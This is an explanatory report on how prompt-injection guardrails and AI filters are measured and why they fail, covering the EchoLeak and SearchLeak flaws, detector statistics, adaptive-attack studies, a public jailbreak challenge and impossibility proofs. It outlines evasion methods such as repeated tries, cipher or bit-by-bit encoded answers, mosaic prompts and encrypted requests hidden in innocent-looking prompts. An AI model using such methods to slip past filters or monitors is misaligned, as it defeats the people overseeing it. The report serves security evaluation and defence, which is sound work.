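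Several sources agree that nobody is known to have used EchoLeak to steal data. Ravia wrote that Aim Labs knew of no affected customers and that Microsoft had confirmed there were none. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft said attackers had not obtained users' data. On 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public, CISA recorded no known exploitation. A later academic case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), lists no attacks outside research.

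Microsoft's advisory for SearchLeak lists the flaw as not exploited, and Exploit Intel's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* records the same assessment from CISA. Microsoft has not revised its advisory since 4 June, before Varonis published its account. The advisory's age matters less than it would for software that customers must update themselves, because Microsoft had already fixed the service for everyone.

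The agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than it looks. Microsoft runs Copilot and has the fullest records of Copilot's activity, so the other sources probably rely heavily on Microsoft's account. Microsoft may well have searched those records thoroughly, but it did not explain in its SearchLeak advisory how it looked for attacks or how far back the records went, and outsiders cannot repeat the search.

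A lack of customer complaints is also weak evidence that nothing leaked. EchoLeak could run without the victim noticing, and Copilot's answer might not mention the hostile email. The browser sent its requests to approved Microsoft addresses, so a company's network monitoring would probably have treated them as normal. SearchLeak left better evidence. Varonis says the victim might see Copilot working for a moment and then get an odd answer, and it advises security teams to look for suspicious Copilot links.

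It is also unclear how long users were exposed. About four months passed between Aim Labs' report of EchoLeak and Microsoft's fix, but someone else could have found the flaw earlier. Microsoft's SearchLeak advisory does not give the dates when the weakness first appeared or when Varonis reported it.

The number of entries in the CVE catalogue is a poor guide to how common such flaws are. Microsoft says it published the SearchLeak entry for transparency, since customers didn't need to take any action. It used the same general title for another Copilot flaw in 2026, so readers learn little from the title. The Grok flaw had no CVE number at the end of August, although Adversa AI could still exploit it that month. A company that publishes more of its flaws can therefore look less safe than one that publishes none.

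SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) lists a related story about Google's finding that malicious prompt injection was increasing but remained unsophisticated. This is some evidence of real attempts, but a count of hostile messages does not show how many assistants followed them or what data they sent.

To answer that, an investigator would need a record of each session, including what the assistant read, which tools it called and the exact data it passed to each. Adversa AI recommends keeping such records because without them nobody can tell what an assistant had read before it acted. A company that did not keep them while a flaw was open cannot recreate them after the fix.

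## How guardrails are measured and what the figures mean

A company with complete records of its assistant's sessions still has to decide what to count. It could count the hostile messages its guardrails blocked, the harmless messages they blocked by mistake, or the attacks that succeeded. Each count gives a different rate, and a product can do very well on one and badly on another.

### Four rates and a worked example

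A tester who knows which messages are hostile can sort a detector's decisions into four groups: hostile messages caught (*C*), hostile messages missed (*M*), harmless messages blocked (*F*) and harmless messages passed (*P*). The miss rate is *M* / (*C* + *M*), and the false positive rate is *F* / (*F* + *P*). Precision, the share of blocked messages that are hostile, is *C* / (*C* + *F*).

The attack success rate is the share of attacks on the whole application that get the attacker what he wanted, such as a forbidden answer or the contents of an email. It is usually lower than the miss rate because the model can refuse attacks that the detector misses. In large tests, another language model, called a judge, often decides which attacks succeeded.

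Suppose an application receives a million requests, of which 0.1 per cent are hostile. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the hostile requests and has a false positive rate of 2 per cent.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Passed | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 20,930 blocked messages, 950 are attacks. That is a precision of about 4.5 per cent, so more than 95 of every 100 blocked messages are harmless. At one minute per message, staff would need about 349 hours to review them all and find the 950 attacks.

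In a test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless messages, the same detector's precision would rise to 95 / 97, or about 98 per cent. Its miss rate and false positive rate would not change, because each is calculated from only one kind of message. Precision depends on how common attacks are, so a developer can't assume that the precision measured on a test set will hold in a live service. For half of the blocks in the original example to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095 per cent, or one harmless request in 1,050.

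Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less useful here. The detector's accuracy is 98.0 per cent, but a detector that never blocked anything would score 99.9 per cent.

### Many tries by the same attacker

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try has the same chance *p* of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

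1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A 2 per cent chance per try becomes 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, over 100 tries.

Published tests of Anthropic's Claude models can be used to check this formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Opus 4.5's results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The news site VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 when it operates a computer through its graphical interface. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The tests differ, so the table doesn't rank the models.

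| Model | Success in one try | Number of tries | Formula's prediction | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every row, and the gap is widest with many tries, probably because a single average hides the difference between easy and hard targets. Suppose the attacker has a 4 per cent chance per try on half the tasks and no chance on the other half. The average is 2 per cent, so the formula predicts 87 per cent success after 100 tries. The attacker would actually succeed on 98 per cent of the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, or 49 per cent overall.

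*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute), also found that repeating attacks made them more successful. Repetition raised the average success rate of attacks that take over agents from 57 to 80 per cent, according to a summary by Weights & Biases. Just two independent tries at 57 per cent would have raised it to about 82 per cent.

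The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from earlier tries. The EchoLeak researchers' chance presumably rose each time they revised their attack. A developer therefore needs more than the success rate for one try, and should know how often attackers succeed within a stated number of tries when they can see the result of each one.

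A success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or targets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long competition in which people tried to make agents built on 22 models break their rules. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attacks succeeded, or about 3.3 per cent. Yet a benchmark that the organisers built from those attacks succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time against the agents they tested. In another competition, which CAISI helped to analyse, most of the more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models failed, but at least one succeeded against each model. A company could therefore truthfully report that its product resisted 97 per cent of attempts even if attackers had made it break every one of its rules.

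### Adding a second rail

Developers often combine rails so that one can catch what another misses. For two rails, the combined miss rate is

(miss rate of rail A) × (share of A's misses that rail B also misses).

If rails A and B each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their errors are independent, together they miss 10% × 10%, or 1 per cent. If B misses half of the attacks that A misses, the combined miss rate is 5 per cent. If B misses exactly the same attacks as A, it stops no additional attacks and the rate stays at 10 per cent.

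It is optimistic to assume that two detectors with similar training data miss attacks independently, since they may rely on the same surface cues. A developer can instead measure the combined miss rate by running both detectors on the same attacks and counting those that get past both.

Adding a second detector also adds false alarms. Suppose the application with a million requests adds one that is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors. It would catch about 47 of the 50 missed attacks, but the two together would block about 39,560 harmless requests instead of 19,980. If the detectors tended to make the same mistakes, the second would add fewer false alarms but also catch fewer of the missed attacks.

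### Whether the guard or the model refused

When a protected application turns away a harmful request, either the guard has blocked it or the model has received it and refused. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that published results normally add the two together and credit the total to the guard. When they counted the two separately, they found that the guard's share depended almost entirely on what text the guard received.

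When the guard blocked a message, it returned a fixed refusal and the model never received the message. The researchers counted blocks by searching the stored answers for that exact refusal. They then used a judge model to find refusals among the remaining answers. No answer could count as both, so the guard's share of all refusals is its blocks divided by the sum of its blocks and the model's refusals.

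The main test put WildGuard, which reads only text, in front of two open models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each condition had 100 prompts. In two of the three settings, the researchers used two published methods to rewrite harmful requests so that their purpose was harder to recognise.

| What the guard read | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
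| The rewritten request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before rewriting | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the image setting, WildGuard had nothing to block because the harmful words weren't in the text. Every refusal came from the model.

When the guard checked the rewritten request, which is what a guard in a real product would see, it blocked 28 to 30 of the 100 prompts. The models refused an even larger number of the remaining prompts, so the guard accounted for less than half of the refusals.

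The 99 per cent figure comes from giving the guard the plain request while sending the model the rewritten one. An attacker would never supply the plain version, so this can't happen in a deployed product. It can easily happen in a test, because benchmarks often store both versions side by side. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of four other test systems and a widely used benchmark, and found that most did not clearly separate what an attacker sends from what the attacker means. They found no published result that this mix-up had inflated, and their only example came from their own measurements.

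The mistake would make a large difference to a buyer. Compared with having no guard, WildGuard reduced attack success by 38 to 59 percentage points when it read the plain request, but by 9 to 20 points when it read what the attacker sent. Another defence, ECSO, reduced attack success by 8 to 38 points with the plain request. With the attacker's version, its effect ranged from a 7-point reduction to a 4-point increase, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

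The guard's share measures how many of the refusals came from the guard, not how much harm it prevented. In a further test with 100 plainly worded harmful requests, WildGuard blocked every request in front of either model, so its share was 100 per cent for both. Without a guard, InternVL3 gave harmful answers to 5 of those requests and Pixtral to 45, so WildGuard prevented nine times as many harmful answers on Pixtral. To measure prevention, a tester has to run the model alone on the same prompts.

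The samples are small, so a count of 28 blocks in 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 38 per cent. However, the researchers repeated the experiment with newly collected answers and got almost the same split. Their attack success rates are less reliable than their block counts because they depend on a judge. Four judge models scored the same stored answers and produced rates that differed by a factor of two to four, mainly because they disagreed about answers that laid out the structure of an attack without the harmful content. The judges agreed on which conditions were safer, but the differences in their rates make it hard to compare attack success rates from papers that used different judges.

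### What a text-only guard does with an image

Zhang and colleagues also compared two text-only guards, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, with GuardReasoner-VL, which reads both text and images. They sent each guard the same plainly worded requests, either as text or as a picture of the text. They then did the same with two sets of harmless requests, one ordinary and one chosen because it tends to cause false alarms. The table shows how many requests out of 100 each guard blocked.

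| Guard | Form of the request | Harmful | Harmless, difficult | Harmless, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

These two guards blocked no images, harmful or harmless, because they accept only text and the test software had to remove each image before calling them. A guard that could read images, but poorly, would miss some harmful ones and block some harmless ones. The two guards' false positive rate of zero on images is misleading without their miss rate, which was 100 per cent.

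Counting only each system's total refusals would have hidden this failure. With InternVL3 as the underlying model, GuardReasoner-VL's system refused all 100 harmful image requests and WildGuard's system refused 91. GuardReasoner-VL itself made 99 of its system's refusals, while WildGuard made none, so all 91 came from InternVL3. Replacing InternVL3 with Pixtral, which is more willing to answer, exposed the failure. Pixtral gave harmful answers to 60 of the image requests without a guard, 59 with WildGuard and 2 with GuardReasoner-VL.

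A false positive rate also depends heavily on the messages in the test. WildGuard blocked 13 per cent of one set of harmless text and 78 per cent of the other. In the example with a million requests, a rate of 13 per cent would mean about 130,000 false alarms. Zhang and colleagues don't offer either figure as an estimate for real traffic, and a developer would need to measure the rate on messages from the application's own users.

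### Fixed test sets and adaptive attacks

Many published miss rates and attack success rates come from a fixed test set, a collection of known attacks that stays the same for every defence tested. Such a set takes few resources to run and gives repeatable results. It is good for checking whether an update has made a guard worse, and a defence that fails against old attacks is clearly inadequate.

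Passing a test made up of known attacks is much weaker evidence than failing it. The attacks succeeded against earlier systems, and developers may have trained their defence on them or similar ones. A real attacker can look for new attacks. Testing with an adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence, is closer to what a real attacker can do.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but with adaptive attacks the rate was above 90 per cent for most of the 12. For MetaSecAlign, for example, the reported rate on one fixed set of attacks was 2 per cent, while the rate with adaptive attacks in the same setting was 96 per cent.

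Four of the defences were detectors that a guardrail framework might use. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71 per cent of the time against PIGuard. Meta reported that Prompt Guard 2 detected 97.5 per cent of attacks on a fixed private benchmark. Both results can be true because a fixed benchmark doesn't test attackers who adapt to the detector. Combining several detectors did not stop the adaptive attacks, which suggests that an attacker can find inputs that all of them miss.

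These percentages may not predict how a live product would fare. In the automated tests against detectors, the attacker received the detector's confidence score, which many products hide. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Their rates are the share of targets on which a search eventually succeeded, so they aren't comparable with success rates per attempt. The tests also used different benchmarks for different defences, and the researchers warn against using the results to rank products.

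But hiding the score may not help much. The study included a competition with more than 500 participants, who had less information than the automated attacks. On a selected group of tasks, automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every task. Any one participant might well have failed on many of them, but a public chatbot also faces many people.

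An adaptive test can't prove that a defence is secure. If the attack succeeds, the defence is broken, but a failed attack may only mean that the testers lacked skill, time or luck. A useful report therefore includes who carried out the test, what they knew about the defence and how many tries they had. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which may make up much of what a business faces.

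### NVIDIA's figures for combined rails

NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports a test of NeMo Guardrails in which detection of policy violations rises to almost 99 per cent as a developer adds rails. The test used 215 conversations with a company chatbot, about a tenth of which had more than one turn. A judge model compared each answer with the expected one.

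| Configuration | Policy violations detected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and company documents only | 75.01% | 0.91 s |
| With content checks on input and output | 83.0% | 1.29 s |
| With jailbreak detection as well | 89.1% | 1.36 s |
| With topic control as well | 98.9% | 1.44 s |

Three-quarters of the violations were already "detected" in the configuration without any rails. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the final figure therefore reflects the model and its instructions as well as the rails. Adding the rails raised detection by about 24 percentage points. That is still a large improvement, because the share of violations that got through fell from 25 per cent to about 1 per cent.

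The increase at each step doesn't measure how good each rail is on its own. Topic control added almost ten points, but that gain depends on how many off-topic requests NVIDIA put in the test and on which other rails were already running. A developer whose users rarely stray off topic might gain much less from topic control.

NVIDIA gives no false positive rate, so a reader can't tell how many ordinary questions the extra rails blocked. It also isn't entirely clear what the percentages count. The text describes a "policy compliance rate", the share of conversations that follow the rules, but the table's heading refers to violations detected. Neither 75.01 nor 98.9 per cent corresponds to a whole number of conversations out of 215, so NVIDIA probably counted individual policy checks or averaged several results. The test used a fixed set of conversations that NVIDIA assembled itself, so it doesn't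 measure resistance to adaptive attacks.

All the rails together added 0.53 seconds to the average answer, making it 58 per cent slower. Users may barely notice this delay in a chat, but an agent that calls its model a dozen times for one task could incur it repeatedly.

NVIDIA's product page advertises larger improvements in compliance, of "over 1.4x" and, with five rails running in parallel, of 1.5 times, which it also calls "~50% better protection". These can't be the results in the table, where the improvement is 98.9 / 75.01, or about 1.3 times. Compliance can't exceed 100 per cent, so a rise of 1.5 times must start from 66.7 per cent or less, but the page doesn't give the starting figure. The claim could describe a rise from 66 to 99 per cent, which would remove nearly all violations, or one from 40 to 60 per cent, which would remove only a third.

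Anthropic's figures for the protections it adds around its own models are more informative, because it tested the same model with and without them against an attacker that adapts. VentureBeat reports that, when Opus 4.8 worked on code, single attacks succeeded 7.03 per cent of the time without the added safeguards and 2.09 per cent with them. But when attackers had up to 200 tries against Opus 4.6 operating a computer, they succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time without the safeguards and still 57.1 per cent with them. These are also a vendor's own figures, but they let a reader see how much the safeguards helped and how much risk remained.

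### Pangea's public challenge

In March 2025, the security company Pangea offered $10,000 in a public competition in which players tried to get secret phrases out of a chatbot. Pangea's *Defending Against Prompt Injection* (2025) gives the results for 11 levels across three "rooms". In Room 1, the only protection was an instruction in the system prompt. Room 2 added filters on the user's messages and the chatbot's answers, and Room 3 added detectors for prompt injection.

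An attempt was one chat session, which could contain several messages. The table adds up the attempts that Pangea lists for each level.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Attempts | 108,544 | 99,137 | 32,069 |
| Successful attempts | 2,978 | 116 | 1 |
| Success rate over all attempts | 2.7% | 0.12% | 0.003% |
| Pangea's average of the level rates | 7% | 0.2% | 0.003% |
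| Players who entered | 806 | 108 | 86 |
| Players who beat every level | 155 | 0 | 1 |

Pangea's best-known finding, that about one in ten attempts beat the instructions in the system prompt, is roughly true of the first three levels of Room 1, where 9 to 12 per cent succeeded. Across the whole room the rate was below 3 per cent, because players made most of their attempts on Level 5, where 0.4 per cent succeeded. The rate is much higher when counted by player, as 19 per cent of those who entered Room 1 beat all five levels.

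BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reported the one-in-ten figure as the rate at which attacks bypass "basic guardrails". Room 1 had no guardrail software, though the phrase could easily suggest that it did.

Pangea concludes that each new type of protection made the chatbot more than ten times as hard to beat, but the results for individual levels don't fit this neatly. Level 5, with only a system prompt, had a success rate of 0.4 per cent, while Level 6, with added filters, had one of 0.6 per cent. Success rates did fall steeply from room to room, and it is reasonable to think the filters and detectors helped. But levels in the same room evidently differed in other ways, and different players reached each room. To isolate the effect of a filter, Pangea would have needed to give similar players the same level with and without it.

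The competition's scoring also affected the rates. Players earned more points for shorter prompts and could repeat a level to improve their score. At least half of the 985 successes on Level 1 must have been repeats, since only 491 players beat any level in Room 1. Players who were trying to keep their prompts short also probably failed more often than attackers who only wanted the secret.

The rate for Room 3 is based on one success in 32,069 attempts. Even if the attempts were random draws, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 1.3 million to one in 5,800. They were not random, because the winner, a professional security tester called Joey Melo, spent two days working out how the defences operated before he beat them. Pangea's average of three successes per 100,000 attempts is therefore a poor guide to the chance that a skilled person will eventually succeed. It also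 doesn't apply to Melo's next attempt, because he already had a method that worked.

In 17,848 attempts over the month, nobody beat Level 10, where the chatbot could answer only "yes" or "no". Pangea acknowledges that players could in theory have extracted the phrase through a series of such answers, so the result does not show that the level was unbeatable.

Pangea had a commercial interest in the outcome. Gamble (2025), in *Pangea Unveils Definitive Study on GenAI Vulnerabilities*, describes the company as a leading provider of AI security guardrails, and the results favour the kinds of protection it sells. Pangea published the counts for every level, so readers can check its percentages, which few vendors allow. But all the players were attackers, so the competition could not measure a false positive rate, and a chatbot that refused every message would have defeated every player.

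## Proofs that no filter can catch everything

A chatbot that refuses every message leaks nothing, so a proof that filters must fail has to require that they also let harmless messages through. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a guardrail "sound" if it blocks every dangerous program and "complete" if it blocks only dangerous ones. Blocking everything is sound and blocking nothing is complete, but the paper proves that no algorithm can be both when the danger depends on how a program behaves. A filter can therefore have a miss rate of zero or a false positive rate of zero, but not both.

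Three other papers apply arguments of this kind to language models. Their assumptions need as much attention as their conclusions. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed such theorems in *Impossibility Results in AI* and found that some were too specific or relied on unstated assumptions that limited their use.

### Filters that judge meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines a filter as a function that passes permitted text and replaces anything else with permitted text, such as a refusal. A syntactic filter checks only the characters, for example against a list of banned words. A semantic filter checks what the text means or does. The paper's main results are about semantic filters.

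The first result covers text that describes a computer program. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A semantic filter for malware would have to decide correctly, for every program, whether its behaviour is malicious.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers above 2 one by one and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is the unproved claim that no such number exists. The program is therefore safe exactly if the conjecture is true, so a filter that certified it as safe would have settled an open problem in mathematics. Running the program would reveal a violation if one occurred, but running it without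 a violation, for however long, can't prove that none will occur later.

Privacy rules are even harder to check. Pérez-Acle considers the rule that a program's published output must be the same whichever of two values a secret has, which is a form of non-interference. No procedure can confirm every case in which a program obeys this rule, or every case in which one breaks it. Two outputs that have matched so far may differ later, and if one stops early, an observer can't tell whether it has finished or is only slow. Removing an employee's number before the model reads the record avoids this problem, because the developer doesn't have to judge an arbitrary program.

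Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. If a program has a time limit, a checker can run it until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take essentially the whole time limit on some programs, so this method is hard to improve on. The theorem also has little bearing on ordinary prose. A rail that checks for insults doesn't have to predict what code will do, although it may have to if a user gives the model a procedure for working out its answer.

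### Answers in code

The second result in *LLM Censorship* holds for texts of limited length, so it is closer to real products. Glukhov and colleagues assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer, such as a cipher, when a user tells it to, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden after the transformation if the user knows how to reverse it. They conclude that a filter that checks only the answer, without information about which transformations the user can reverse, must permit every text or none.

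To prove this, suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others. Take any permitted text, such as a weather report. Some code turns a forbidden text into that exact weather report, and the user may know the code. The filter can't rule this out, so by the second assumption it must forbid the weather report. The same argument applies to every other permitted text.

The proof's weak point is that it counts a text as forbidden if someone could conceivably decode it into something harmful, without showing that anyone could arrange this in practice. If a user has a code book in which the weather report stands for a particular forbidden text, the user already has that text. To learn something new, the user needs a general code, such as encryption, that works on text the user hasn't seen. Encrypted text normally looks like random characters, and a filter can block unreadable answers.

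Glukhov and colleagues also exclude filters that see the user's message together with the answer. Such a filter could detect the request to use a code. It would still have difficulty interpreting complicated instructions, but the all-or-nothing result would not apply to it.

### Harmless parts of a forbidden whole

A filter can also classify every answer correctly and still fail, because a user can collect permitted pieces from separate conversations and combine them into something prohibited. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. Their example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. Many of its functions appear in ordinary software, so checking them one at a time gives a filter no grounds to block them. The argument applies to syntactic filters too.

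The user has to know how to put the pieces together. Any forbidden text can be spelled with the letters of the alphabet, but a user who gets those letters from a model learns nothing. Glukhov and colleagues therefore say that the risk has to be assessed case by case. It is greater when the model supplies difficult pieces and the user needs only a simple plan to assemble them.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a worst case in which the application permits only two answers. The user assigns 0 to one and 1 to the other, and has the model spell out a forbidden text one bit at a time. For example, thirty yes-or-no questions are enough to identify a nine-digit number. The researchers conclude that an output filter can be safe against this only if it permits a single answer. In 2023 they thought GPT-4 would struggle to carry out the procedure perfectly but expected later models to manage it.

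One proposal is to restrict the model to a list of templates that the developer has checked and approved in advance. A list of two or more templates is still open to the bit-by-bit method unless the developer also restricts what users can ask. With both restrictions, a model that always gives the same answer to the same request could be replaced by a look-up table, which would be safe but much less useful.

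### A filter with less computing power than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how to hide an encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt, so that the model can recover the request but a weaker filter cannot detect it.

Ball and colleagues consider a powerful model that nobody fully trusts and a filter that reads each prompt before the model does. The filter can query the model during training, but it can't inspect the model's internal workings, and it runs much faster than the model. It also has to accept innocent prompts with high probability, so it can't block everything. They represent innocent prompts with a generator, a simple language model that can produce a great variety of them.

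The main theorem states that for any such generator there is a second one, about as fast, whose prompts can lead some model to produce harmful answers. No filter that runs significantly faster than that model can reliably tell the two generators' prompts apart. The theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

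The puzzle in the proof uses repeated squaring. In a small example, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 55. The results begin 4, 16, 36, 31, and the tenth is 16. Someone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can take a shortcut. They multiply 5 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 40, then divide 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 40, which leaves a remainder of 24. The answer is the remainder when 2²⁴ is divided by 55, which is also 16. The shortcut's exponent stays below 40 even for a billion squarings. In a real puzzle, the number in place of 55 is so large that other people can't find its factors, so they have to do the squarings one after another. Nobody has proved that there is no faster way, but decades of cryptographic experience support the assumption.

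The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an ordinary-looking prompt. A language model normally chooses at random between equally likely words. The attacker's generator uses the puzzle and the encrypted request to make those choices instead. Because both look random, the prompt reads like any other. The target model recovers the puzzle and the encrypted request from the word choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't detect the harmful request.

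The proof concerns a model that Ball and colleagues designed for the purpose, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. In the formal version, the model already has the list of harmful requests, and the hidden message is very short. The model behaves exactly like a normal one on nearly all innocent prompts, so a buyer who tested it with ordinary questions would probably notice nothing. The theorem is therefore most relevant to a company that uses a model whose maker it doesn't trust. It doesn't establish that any model on the market can be attacked this way.

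The required difference in speed is also large. If the puzzle takes *t* steps, the formal theorem covers filters that take fewer than roughly *t*^ε steps, where ε is some unspecified number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, a puzzle that takes a trillion steps would defeat filters limited to about a million. The theorem does not cover a guard model that needs a tenth or a hundredth of the main model's time, as many real ones do. Detectors do miss text that a larger model understands, but the evidence for that comes from tests.

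Ball and colleagues also prove that even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail if the attacker and the model share a secret key, or if the model has a public key that the attacker can use. These results assume that the filter can't break the encryption and that the model cooperates with the attacker.

Another theorem, about filters on answers, assumes a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult. Ball and colleagues construct this measure so that a text counts as harmful if a puzzle hidden in it has a harmful solution. The puzzle is too long for any practical computer to solve, so no reader could extract the harmful text either. They also give a more realistic example, a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer, where the harm is hard to recognise in advance. But the theorem doesn't show that business plans have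 the mathematical structure its proof requires.

Ball and colleagues defend contrived examples by pointing to Ethereum, a platform for programs that handle digital money. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million by exploiting a weakness that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason to take the construction seriously, but the paper's conclusion, that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, is proven only for the models it constructs.

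### From Gödel's theorem to prompts

The broadest claim is that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues this in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026, and NIST announced it in June as a mathematical proof that some prompt will always make a system disregard its rules. Help Net Security reported the claim under the headline *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

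The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that any consistent set of mathematical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A very short program can print one letter a million times, but a text of a million random letters probably has no program much shorter than itself.

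Vassilev begins with a policy and the set of prompts that it "deems unacceptable and blocks". This set is infinite, because adding harmless words to a blocked prompt gives a longer one that should also be blocked. He then defines a checker, which accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. He proves that for every checker there is a true statement it can never accept.

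The statement "no program of *n* bits or fewer prints the prompt *x*" must be true of some blocked prompts, since there are infinitely many of them and only finitely many programs that short. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of it for some prompt. Somebody could then write a program that goes through prompts and proofs in order until the checker accepts a proof, then prints the prompt it refers to. The program has to contain *n*, but even a million takes only 20 bits to write. If the rest of the program took 10,000 bits, a program of 10,020 bits would print a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify any such proof.

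As a statement about program lengths, this is Chaitin's theorem, and it is sound. But Vassilev's conclusion that some hostile prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from it. The unprovable statement is about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail will block it. The prompt *x* also comes from the set that the policy blocks, so by definition it doesn't get through.

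A filter can enforce a policy completely even when the theorem applies. Suppose a rail blocks every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, and no checker can prove certain facts about how compressible they are. A few lines of code can still block them all. An attacker can ask about explosives in other words because the rule doesn't express everything its author meant, but the theorem doesn't cover that difference between rule and intent.

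The set could instead mean all the prompts that the policy ought to block. The search program in the proof would then need a way to recognise these prompts, because it goes through the members of the set. If a program can recognise them all, it is a perfect filter, though perhaps a very slow one. If no program can, the search can't run as Vassilev describes it. Searching through all texts instead, as Chaitin's theorem allows, would repair the proof, but harmful prompts would then play no part in it.

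Vassilev gives a second version of the proof for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete table of right decisions exists in principle and would be a perfect filter. He points out that no organisation could test so many prompts. That is true and matters in practice, but it is an argument about resources and doesn't need Gödel's results. The finite proof is also flawed because the statement about *x* is false in one of its two cases, yet Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove it as support for a theorem about true statements.

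*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses the same theorem by Chaitin to argue for a narrower conclusion, that no fixed formal verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases are complex enough. A system that refused whatever it couldn't certify would reject some acceptable requests, but it wouldn't have to let a harmful one through.

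Vassilev's proof appears to have no published critique, but the gap is visible in the proof itself. His practical conclusion may still be right. He also argues informally that language is ambiguous and offers endless ways to disguise an intention. Adaptive attacks have beaten most of 12 published defences, which supports that argument better than the theorem does.

### Rare failures and determined attackers

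Even a valid theorem of this kind doesn't give the probability that an attack will succeed. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the cases his theorem describes were rare, but they are certain to occur when a program is written to defeat a particular checker. He cautions that random programs don't represent what real AI agents write.

The papers also differ in how much they would help an attacker. Glukhov and colleagues describe general methods, but these need a capable model and a user with the right knowledge. Ball and colleagues' hidden prompts are quick to generate but work only on the model built to read them. Vassilev stresses that his proof does not show how to find a prompt that bypasses the guardrails.

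A developer can also choose which error to accept. Pérez-Acle proves that any set of rules that certifies only safe programs will leave out some safe program about as long as the rules themselves, so adding more rules will never cover every safe program. Each omission causes a false alarm rather than a leak. A gatekeeper can still work if someone can write a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. Some harmless programs will be missing from the list, and the business has to decide whether it can do without them.

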